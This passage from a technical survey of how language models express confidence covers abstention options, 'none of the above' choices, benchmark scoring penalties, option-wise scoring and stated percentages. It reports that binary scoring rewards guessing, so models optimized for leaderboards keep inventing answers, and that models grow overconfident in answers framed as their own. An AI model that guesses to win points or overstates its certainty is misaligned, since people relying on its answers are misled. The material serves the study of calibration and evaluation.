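With "I don't know", all three models selected more answers, both right and wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that models would rather pick a wrong answer than admit ignorance, perhaps because of training on human preferences. A simpler explanation is that the two options mean different things. Once the program has removed all the right answers, "none of the above" is correct, and a model that recognizes this has no reason to choose "I don't know". The differences are only 1 to 2 percentage points in the first column, but they go in the same direction for every model.

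Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, studied how questions that a model lacks the knowledge to answer differ from questions that have no answer. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters gave free-form answers. Wagner divided the questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer. The main measure of confidence was the average log probability of the tokens in the model's answer.

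This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it hardly separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. For Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Across the five models, a classifier trained on the confidence measures predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but whether the question had an answer with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67 (0.5 is chance).

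The models' internal activations contained much more of this information. A classifier trained on them recognized unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.87, because the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different vocabulary. Wagner therefore repeated the test with 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which contained a false assumption.

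| Source of the prediction | AUROC for spotting a false assumption |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the question is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Internal activations | 0.69–0.73 |

On these questions, the models' confidence in their answers was nearly useless for detecting false assumptions. A benchmark that scores abstention with one confidence threshold would miss most of this failure. Wagner used one threshold for whether the question has an answer and another for whether the model's answer is right. With limits on both kinds of error, Llama 3.1 8B could still give 75% of its correct answers using the two thresholds, compared with 31% using a single confidence threshold.

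Wagner's questions had no answer options, so the study doesn't show how models would use an "unknown" option. It does show why the rate at which a model picks "unknown" is hard to interpret. If a model picks it on 20% of questions, half of those could be questions with false assumptions that it handled well, and the other half questions it should have been able to answer.

### When scoring rewards guessing

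Leaving out an abstain option creates a different problem by rewarding guesses. On MMLU, a model that guesses blindly among four answers earns an average of 0.25 points per question, while a model that declines to answer earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that such scoring helps explain why models continue to invent answers, since developers optimize them to do well on tests. It proposes changing how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored, because adding more tests for invented answers would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

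*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) proposes that benchmarks score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, report how often each model abstains, identify the questions on which abstaining is correct, and publish calibration measures beside accuracy. Ravikumar also uses published SimpleQA results to show how much the scoring can change a ranking. The scores below are points per 100 questions, with 1 point for a right answer, none for an abstention and a penalty of 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer.

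| Model | Not attempted | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that never answers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |

GPT-4o ranked second of eight models in accuracy but sixth when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, although it answered fewer than 6% of the questions correctly. A model that never answered would have beaten all eight at either penalty. Ravikumar accepts that such a ranking can correctly reflect how much errors matter and still be useless as a guide to ability, and therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties. These penalties can be expressed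 as a single list of confidence thresholds, because any set of rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions that implies the same threshold for answering produces the same ranking.

The models in the table answered only once, and Ravikumar applied the penalties afterwards, so the new ranking doesn't measure how well the models would adapt if told about a penalty in advance.

Abstention also makes calibration harder to compare. If one model answers nearly every question and another answers only the quarter that are easiest for it, the second may have a better ECE just because the questions it answered were easier. Ravikumar therefore considers calibration figures strictly comparable only when the models answer the same share of questions.

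The benchmark by Ye and colleagues has both this problem and the earlier one. It offers "I don't know" but always marks it wrong, and two of its three prompts tell the model to make its best effort and select the correct answer. A model that follows those instructions should guess, so a low rate of choosing "I don't know" is not evidence that it is sure of its answers.

### The case for "none of the above"

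*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, which tests whether models can reject every listed answer to a question about an image. Each of its 22,831 questions has four substantive options and "none of the above", which is right 14.57% of the time, so the objections to an option that is never right don't apply. One image shows a loaf of bread on a table, and the model has to avoid answering that there is one sandwich.

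The last column below gives d′, calculated from the two columns before it. It estimates, in standard deviations, how much a model's evidence for "none" differs between the two kinds of question, and is meant to be independent of how readily the model chooses that option. A value of 0 means the model can't distinguish the two kinds.

| Model | Accuracy when a listed answer is right | Chooses "none" when it is right | Chooses "none" when it is wrong | d′ |
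|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0% | 34.6% | 1.6% | 1.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 51.8% | 4.7% | 1.72 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 38.4% | 3.1% | 1.57 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 78.6% | 43.5% | 4.2% | 1.56 |
| Cambrian | 53.9% | 65.3% | 28.6% | 0.96 |

The strongest reason to include questions in which every description is false is that they reveal errors ordinary questions miss. Of the 27 models Tong and colleagues tested, Qwen3-VL-235B scored highest on ordinary questions, but it picked a false description about two-thirds of the time when every description was false. Tam and colleagues give another reason to include such questions: they found that these separate strong models from weak ones better than ordinary questions do.

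HumbleBench also shows that a model can easily seem better at recognizing when "none" is correct just because it chooses "none" more often. Gemini 3 Flash chose "none" correctly far more often than Qwen3-VL-235B did, but their d′ values are almost the same. Cambrian had the highest rate of correct "none" answers of any model, largely because it chose the option so often. Tong and colleagues found the same thing when they told 20 open models to choose "none" if the visual evidence was insufficient. Correct choices of the option rose from 26% to 37% and wrong ones from 5% to 11%, but average d′ fell slightly, from 1.15 to 1.02.

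A test-taker with a d′ of 1.72 would make the fewest mistakes about whether the answer was listed by choosing "none" on only about 43% of the questions where it is right, because "none" is wrong on 85% of all questions. Gemini 3 Flash chose it on 52% of those where it is right, so missing it about half the time is no sign of reluctance. The model's main weakness is that it often fails to detect that a description is false.

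Tong and colleagues report that people reject false options much more reliably than any of the models. Their five annotators chose "none" on 67.5% of the questions where it was right, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on 52.5% of the same questions. But the annotators also chose it wrongly more often, 7.6% of the time against 3.3%. Both pairs of rates give a d′, a measure of how well they distinguish the two kinds of question, of about 1.9. The higher human rate may therefore reflect a greater willingness to choose "none", although it rests on only 40 answers. In a separate test where "none" was always right, the annotators chose it 62.0% of the time and GLM-4.1V-Thinking 60.8%, while the open models averaged 24%.

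One variant of HumbleBench treats a catch-all option as an abstain option. Tong and colleagues replaced the images with random noise and counted "none of the above" as the only acceptable answer. The open models chose it 54% of the time on average, ranging from 13% for VILA1.5 to 91% for Qwen2.5-VL. But a model that sees only noise has no evidence about the color of a sky, for example, so "I can't tell" would be a better answer than claiming that the sky has none of the listed colors. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added "Unknown" to yes/no questions about images and found a similar spread when it degraded or removed the images, with some models rarely choosing the option and others choosing it freely. The paper attributes this spread mainly to different habits of expressing uncertainty.

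### Checks a benchmark can run

A benchmark can isolate the effect of an extra option by asking each question in four versions, with the right answer either included or left out, and the extra option either included or left out. When the extra option is "none of the above", each version has a different use.

| | Without "none of the above" | With "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer listed** | Ordinary accuracy and confidence | How often the model wrongly rejects the list |
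| **Right answer missing** | How confident the model is in a false answer | How often the model correctly rejects the list |

Comparing the two versions in the top row shows how much the option hurts performance when it isn't needed. Benchmarks should always report results for the two versions on the right together, because a model can raise its score on the bottom one just by choosing "none" more often. If the model returns probabilities, an AUROC for the catch-all can separate the model's ability to recognize when "none" is correct from its willingness to choose it, as Demir's did for legal questions. The benchmark should also vary the option's place in the list to limit position effects. The model Ovis-2 tended to choose the last option on any list, and when Tong and colleagues shuffled the options, its rate of wrongly choosing "none" fell from 12.8% to 2.3%.

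Benchmark designers should know the share of questions where the catch-all is right and, ideally, state it in the prompt. If the benchmark uses conformal prediction, this share also has to be the same in the calibration and test questions. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of questions when it is a listed answer and 62% when it is "none of the above". Overall coverage is 90% if "none" is right on 15% of questions, but under 79% if "none" is right on half. The coverage guarantee fails because the test questions no longer resemble the calibration questions.

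Faulty answer keys can change this share without anyone noticing. Gema and colleagues, whom Ravikumar cites, found errors in 6.5% of MMLU questions on average and in 57% of the virology questions. When no other listed answer is correct, a model that chooses "none of the above" is right but gets no credit.

Testing several wordings of each option would show how much a result depends on phrasing. If one wording gives an error rate of 20% and another gives 40%, publishing only the 30% average would hide the most important finding, which is that the error rate changes with the wording. The wordings should all have the same meaning, so "none of these answers is correct" can replace "none of the above", but "insufficient information" cannot. A benchmark meant to measure ignorance as well needs a separate abstain option with a stated reward, and questions with false assumptions need their own option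 too.

Finally, a benchmark should report renormalized confidence beside raw confidence. In the Canberra example with "none of the above", the renormalized figure is 0.71 and the raw figure is 0.60. Suppose a model behaves this way on every question and is right 70% of the time. If the right answer is always listed, the raw figure makes the model look underconfident by 10 points, although its confidence among the other options is well calibrated and its only error is giving 15% to "none of the above", which is never right. If the right answer is missing from 15% of the lists, the raw figure should be compared with accuracy over all questions, and the renormalized figure applies only to questions where the answer is listed.

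## Which answer formats give more faithful confidence?

No format is best on every measure, and no study has ranked them all on the same models and questions. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option made Jev's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but made the confidence of several other decision models worse at it. Models that state their confidence in words did better when they spread it over several possible answers than when they gave one percentage, except in mathematics.

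The formats also differ in cost and in whether they can reveal that the right answer is missing from the list.

| Format | Model calls | Needs | Can reveal a missing answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 1 | Token probabilities or a decision model | No |
| List with a catch-all | 1 | Token probabilities or a decision model | Yes |
| Yes/no question about each option | 1 per option | Token probabilities or a decision model | Yes, before normalization |
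| One stated percentage | 1 | Text only | Sometimes |
| Stated percentages for several answers | 1, with more text | Text only | Yes, if they include a catch-all |
| Agreement among samples | 10 or more | Text only | No |

Some answer formats are not available for every model. According to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Anthropic does not report token probabilities, so users of its models must rely on stated confidence or repeated sampling. With decision models, extra questions are cheap. Li and colleagues paid about 8 cents for 3,360 Jev calls. Putting ten questions in one request changed the answers no more than repeating a request did.

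### Asking about each option separately

Option-wise scoring replaces one question about a list with a yes/no question about each option. Du and colleagues tested it in their medical study. They illustrate it with a patient whose scan shows an inflamed appendix. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.84 for appendicitis and 0.02 for each of three other diagnoses. To get probabilities that add up to one, they divide each option's probability of "yes", $q_k$, by the total:

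$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_j q_j}$$

The total is 0.90, so appendicitis gets 0.84 / 0.90, or 0.93.

They then measured Jev's accuracy on its most confident answers across all 8,742 questions. The ranges cover two versions of Jev.

| | Choosing from the list | Option-wise scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when confidence is at least 0.90 | 79.4–80.3% | 90.3–97.0% |
| Share of answers with that confidence | 39.9–42.3% | 18.8–24.7% |
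| Accuracy on the most confident 5% | 94.1–95.4% | 99.3–99.5% |
| Accuracy on the most confident 25% | 90.0–90.1% | 90.3–92.5% |

The comparison at the 0.90 threshold favors option-wise scoring because it keeps only about half as many answers there as choosing from the list does. The last two rows are fairer because both methods keep the same number of answers. Among the most confident 5% (437 answers), option-wise scoring got 2 or 3 wrong, while choosing from the list got 20 to 26 wrong. Among the most confident 25%, the advantage of option-wise scoring shrinks to at most 2.5 percentage points.

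Option-wise scoring does better at 5% partly because it breaks many ties. When choosing from the list, Jev-1.13 gave 1,819 answers (21%) a probability of exactly 1, and 102 of them were wrong. A program that keeps the top 5% has to pick arbitrarily among these answers. Their underlying probabilities may differ, but Jev returns only two decimals. With option-wise scoring, Jev's yes/no probabilities always stayed between 0.01 and 0.99 in the tests by Li and colleagues, and dividing them by a total produces finer values.

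At the 0.90 threshold, 70% to 78% of the answers that option-wise scoring kept came from two of the 15 datasets, on which Jev was more than 94% accurate. Some of the gain therefore comes from recognizing an easy type of question, which won't help a program that handles only one type.

For other decision models, option-wise scoring made the ranking worse. D3-27B's accuracy on its most confident 20% of answers fell from 97.9% to 91.5%. All four models in the StartLux family also did worse at every coverage level Du and colleagues tested. Among ordinary language models, the method changed accuracy even without filtering. Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.8 points and Baichuan-M3-235B lost 6.2, but Kimi-K2.6 gained 5.4.

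### What normalization throws away

Dividing by the total discards the chance that no option is right. Suppose the four probabilities of "yes" in the appendicitis example were a tenth as large. They would add up to 0.09, leaving 0.91 for some other diagnosis, but the normalized score for appendicitis would still be 0.93. Normalized scores are therefore conditional on the correct answer being on the list, just as forced-choice confidence is. A program that has to detect incomplete lists should save the total before dividing.

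The total of a model's probabilities for the listed answers is only a rough guide to whether the right answer is missing. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about three labels, exactly one of which applied, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average and to more than one on 159 of 160 items. Such an excess could hide a real chance that the answer is missing, and it can be much larger on long lists. When Deußer and colleagues asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.209, although only 4.1% of the labels applied. Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite error in the three-label test. Its token probabilities added up to 0.71, as if there were a 29% chance of a fourth label.

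Individual yes/no probabilities can be unreliable as well. Munot asked three decision models about each tool, passage or legal article separately. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 3 to 9 percentage points, but easy rejections lowered this average. Between 46% and 78% of the answers had a probability below 0.1, and at least 92% of those were for wrong choices. Among the remaining answers, where a threshold such as 0.50 would fall, the ECE was 8 to 18 points. In one group of answers about human rights cases, the gap between the probability and the observed frequency reached 40 points.

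Munot's results are compatible with the medical study's. Munot tested calibration, whereas Du and colleagues tested whether answers with higher scores are right more often. That can be true even when the scores are poorly calibrated.

When several options were right, models were better at finding the full set from a list than through yes/no questions in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset that Munot tested. With the best threshold for each format, Jev selected exactly the right tools for 57% of requests when it saw the list and 31% when it answered yes/no questions. However, the probabilities on a list must add up to one, so several right options have to share that total. When a list contained five identical copies of a right choice, each should have received 0.20, but the gap between the highest and lowest copy averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 for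 the other two models.

One reason may be that a yes/no question is sensitive to its wording. In Munot's example, the question is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and two passages each give one player's date of birth. Jev gave a probability of 0.14 that Sharapova's passage "supports the answer" and 0.52 that it has information that "answers part of the question". The second wording fits better because answering the question takes both dates.

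Even with precise wording, the yes/no and list formats give different probabilities for the same label. In the study by Li and colleagues, Jev's probabilities differed by 0.091 on average between the two formats. Normalizing the yes/no probabilities did not reduce the difference, which was then 0.096. A threshold that works for one format therefore may not work for the other.

### Questions with known probabilities

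On most tests, nobody knows what probability a model should give to an answer. Porcedda avoided this problem by using questions that contain enough information to calculate the right probability. In one, a box holds 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs", and the model has to judge the statement that a randomly drawn object is a zor. The study used 92 such problems, presented in 365 versions.

Jev judged each statement in three formats: a yes/no question, a choice between "True" and "False", and a ten-level scale from "Completely false" to "Completely true". Porcedda converted the scale to a probability by giving the levels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and averaging them, weighted by the probability Jev gave each level. The score is the overlap with the truth, or one minus the absolute error.

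| Format | Mean overlap | Mean difference between equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | 0.918 | 0.044 |
| Ten-level scale | 0.886 | 0.066 |
| Choice between "True" and "False" | 0.764 | 0.100 |

Answers in the yes/no format were the most accurate and changed least when Porcedda presented the same numbers differently, for example as a table instead of a sentence. This is good evidence about how Jev reports a probability it can calculate, but weaker evidence about questions where the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge.

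Porcedda's explanation for the poor results with two options is that Jev also has a hidden third answer, "uncertain". If the hidden probabilities of true, uncertain and false are $\pi_T$, $\pi_U$ and $\pi_F$, and Jev drops the middle one, it will report

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\pi_T}{\pi_T + \pi_F} = \frac{\pi_T}{1 - \pi_U}.$$

To estimate the hidden share, Porcedda took $\pi_T$ from the ten-level scale and fitted a curve to the results:

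$$\pi_U = \pi_T^{0.530}\,(1-\pi_T)^{1.011}$$

When $\pi_T$ is 0.400, the probability of "uncertain" is 0.367 and the probability of "false" is 0.233. The reported probability of "True" is 0.400 / (0.400 + 0.233), or 0.632. The correction reverses this calculation, turning a reported 0.632 back into 0.400.

The correction can change what a program does. Suppose acting on a wrong judgment carries a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person carries a loss of 45. At a probability of 0.632, treating the statement as true has the lowest expected loss, 36.8. At 0.400, treating it as false is best, with an expected loss of 40. Porcedda also suggests keeping the uncertain share as an interval, here from 0.400 to 0.767. Acting on either judgment then has a worst-case expected loss of at least 60, so a program that minimizes the worst case passes the case to a person.

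The evidence for a hidden "uncertain" answer is weaker than these figures suggest. Porcedda chose the curve after seeing the results, then scored it on the same problems. The curve also favours "true" in a way that ignorance alone wouldn't explain. When true and false are equally likely, it assigns 0.50 to "true", 0.34 to "uncertain" and 0.16 to "false", so Jev would report a 76% chance of "True". A model that was merely unsure and dropped "uncertain" should report 50%.

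Ordinary overconfidence combined with a preference for "True" explains the pattern about as well. Overconfidence multiplies the log odds of the true probability by a number above 1, and a preference for one answer adds a constant to them. Multiplying by 1.55 and adding 1.2 gives a curve within 4 percentage points of Porcedda's for probabilities from 10% to 90%. Researchers could test the two explanations by reversing the order of the options, rewording the statements so that "False" becomes the likelier answer, and adding "uncertain" as an option to see whether it receives the predicted share. Porcedda acknowledges that the results don't prove that Jev represents a third answer internally.

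The headline improvement in median overlap, from 0.771 to 0.978, also compares two different things, because the 0.978 is the score for an interval, which counts as perfect whenever it contains the true probability. The intervals were 0.292 wide on average, and they start from the ten-level answer, which was already fairly accurate. The corrected single probability has a median overlap of 0.903. Its mean overlap is 0.880, lower than the 0.918 Jev achieved when Porcedda simply asked a yes/no question.

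### "None of the above" as a warning signal

A catch-all can be useful even if the model isn't allowed to choose it. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, had a model write several answers to an open question and then pick the best from a list of them plus "none of the above". Their program ignored the catch-all when selecting an answer but recorded its probability. It then asked the model separately whether the selected answer was right, and calculated

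$$s = P(\text{yes}) - P(\text{none of the above}).$$

The score is high only if the model accepts the answer and doesn't reject the whole list. A program can use the score to rank answers, but because it can range from −1 to 1, a score of 0.70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right.

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and four open models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters. Each model wrote four answers to every question in three datasets. The table shows the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, averaged over all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

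| Confidence score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the selected answer on the list | 0.53 |
| Probability of "none of the above", reversed | 0.60 |
| Yes/no probability for the selected answer | 0.64 |
| Yes/no probability minus "none of the above" | 0.66 |
| P(True) for a single answer | 0.63 |

The probability of the selected answer was barely better than chance. Paraphrases probably explain much of this. When the researchers asked which US state produces the most peaches, three of GPT-4.1's four answers were different wordings of "California". A model that is certain of California may still split its probability among those three. "None of the above" avoids this problem, because the model can give it an equally low probability however many paraphrases of the right answer are listed.

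Using the catch-all's probability improved the AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons. The gain averaged 7 points when this probability replaced the selected answer's probability, but only 2 points when the program subtracted it from the yes/no probability.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the last row, which is a simpler method. The model writes one answer and is then asked in a second prompt whether that answer is true. In their tests, the probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included solved examples, and the method worked better when the model could also see other answers it had written. Kapikiran and colleagues found no benefit, on average, from showing the model alternative answers.

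GPT-OSS-120B lowers the average for P(True) because it scored at chance on all three datasets. The other four models averaged 0.665 with P(True) and 0.667 with the subtraction method, which needs six model calls instead of two. A catch-all signal is therefore worth the extra calls mainly when the program has to generate several answers anyway, or when P(True) doesn't work for the chosen model.

### Confidence stated in words

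Stated percentages are unreliable when a model has to judge each option separately. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured confidence in all four options of MMLU questions, including the wrong ones. These are averages for six instruction-tuned models in their usual chat format:

| Confidence measure | ECE |
|---|---|
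| Token probabilities of the four letters | 0.22 |
| P(True) for each option | 0.29 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage for each option | 0.61 |

Only a quarter of the options were right, so a model that gave every option 86% confidence would also have an ECE of 0.61. The models accepted almost any answer proposed in the prompt. Asking for a percentage for the chosen answer alone is a different method, and *JEV versus LLMs* cites a 2023 study in which such percentages were often better calibrated than repeated sampling for GPT-4 and other models of that time.

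Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. The model was 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as its own earlier reply than in the same answer presented as the user's, depending on the measure. Attributing the answer to the user in the prompt lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 and required no retraining.

Stated percentages are also coarse. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for probabilities, 70% of the probabilities it gave were either 0.95 or 0.05. Confidence thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 would therefore select nearly the same answers.

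Making the model consider alternatives corrects some of its overconfidence. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) have the model write several competing answers and rate its confidence in each one separately, then divide each rating by the total. If the model is 90% confident in each of three incompatible answers, each ends up with about 33%. They combine these adjusted ratings with the agreement among repeated samples. With 10 model calls, the combined method did better than sample agreement alone with 100.

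Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask for everything in one reply. The model lists the possible answers and gives them percentages that add up to 100. They compared this format with a single percentage and with two guesses that each have their own percentage. The results for GPT-4.1 are:

| Stated format | Multiple choice: ECE | Multiple choice: AUROC | Open questions: ECE | Open questions: AUROC |
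|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one percentage | 0.263 | 0.65 | 0.277 | 0.68 |
| Two guesses | 0.178 | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.71 |
| Full distribution | 0.136 | 0.76 | 0.100 | 0.72 |

The format made the models' confidence more faithful but barely changed their accuracy. This advantage remained after the researchers trained smaller models to state calibrated confidence.

For open questions, the model writes its own list of answers and distributes probability across them and "none of the above". Removing "none of the above" raised the expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B. The option makes sense here because the model can't list every possible answer. Without it, the listed answers get probability that belongs to the missing ones.

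Asking for a distribution worked less well than asking for a single percentage on olympiad mathematics. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, and its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a model solving a problem step by step usually reaches one result and has no plausible alternatives to list. Training removed most of this decline. A distribution takes more text than a single percentage, but it made better use of repeated sampling. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it matched the best Brier score of the strongest alternative with about a sixth of the computation.

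### The same answer with a different confidence

A model's confidence in an answer can change a lot with the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probability of answers that five open models had already written, placing each answer after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers also changed, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

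These shifts are large enough to change whether stated confidence or token probability scores better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 on the same answers, which was higher than token probability's with one prompt and lower with the other. The better method switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only clear cases. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt, and little came from where the answer began.

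Confidence was more stable across prompts when the models saw the options and answered with a letter. Changing the prompt shifted the AUROC comparison by only 0.04 on average and never changed which method was better. Calibration still depended heavily on the prompt for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

Stated confidence also depends on superficial details. Kim and Kang gave the models correct answers under two accepted names, and confidence was 11 points higher for the name the dataset uses as its standard answer. Confidence in this standard answer was only 6 points higher than in a plausible wrong one.

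Showing answer options can also improve calibration without improving a model's ability to assess its own answers. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 4,326 factual questions with and without four options. The options lowered the ECE from 0.450 to 0.037 and raised accuracy from 35% to 73%. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply an average confidence of about 80% without options and 77% with them. Calibration would then have improved mainly because the questions became easier, since confidence hardly changed.

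### A procedure for practical use

A program that acts on a model's choice from a list must determine which option is best, whether the list contains the answer, and whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Handling these questions separately is safer, because a single probability from a list that includes "none of the above" or "I don't know" combines them.

A good first step is to measure forced-choice confidence, with no catch-all or abstain option on the list, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their first stage before they let the models abstain. The next step is to compare that confidence with accuracy on labelled cases from the application itself, where the right answer is on the list, and correct it with a temperature if necessary. If accuracy in a group of answers is about 70%, estimating it with a standard error of 5 points takes 84 cases in that group. The same cases can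 show whether option-wise scoring ranks the model's answers better.

The next step is to ask the model, in a separate request, whether the correct answer is on the list. This step is unnecessary if something outside the model guarantees that it is. Otherwise, the question needs a calibration test on complete lists and lists without the right answer, mixed in the proportion expected in real use. Asking this question is likely to be the least reliable step, since models often fail to notice that the right answer is missing when the wrong options are plausible. An alternative is to add a catch-all option, such as "none of the above", to a second version of the list and use the probability the model gives it, but this needs the same calibration test.

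Multiplying the two calibrated probabilities gives the chance that the chosen option is right. The program can then apply Chow's rule to the costs. If a wrong action costs $C_w$ and a review by a person costs $C_r$, it should act only when

$$P(\text{option right}) > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_w}.$$

Suppose that sending a support ticket to the wrong team costs $10 and having an employee read it costs $3, so the threshold for sending it without a reading is 0.70. The model chooses billing with a forced-choice confidence of 0.85, and there is a 0.80 chance that one of the four listed teams should handle the ticket. The chance that billing is right is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, so an employee should read the ticket. If we had used only the forced-choice confidence, the ticket would have gone to billing. If reading costs $4 instead, the threshold drops to 0.60 and the ticket goes to billing, without another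 call to the model.

Keeping the rewards and penalties outside the prompt also means the model doesn't have to weigh them. In Moon's tests, small models hardly responded to the size of the reward for abstaining, and I-CALM found that models were far more sensitive to rewards than to penalties.

None of the studies above tested this whole procedure, so its error rate in a new application has to be measured on that application's own cases. A program that can use several candidate answers could instead return a conformal prediction set, and a developer who can retrain a decision model could use CORE to make its probabilities more consistent across lists. In every case, the calibration applies only to the prompt, option wording and model version that produced it, and must be checked again if any of them changes, even if the model's answers stay the same.
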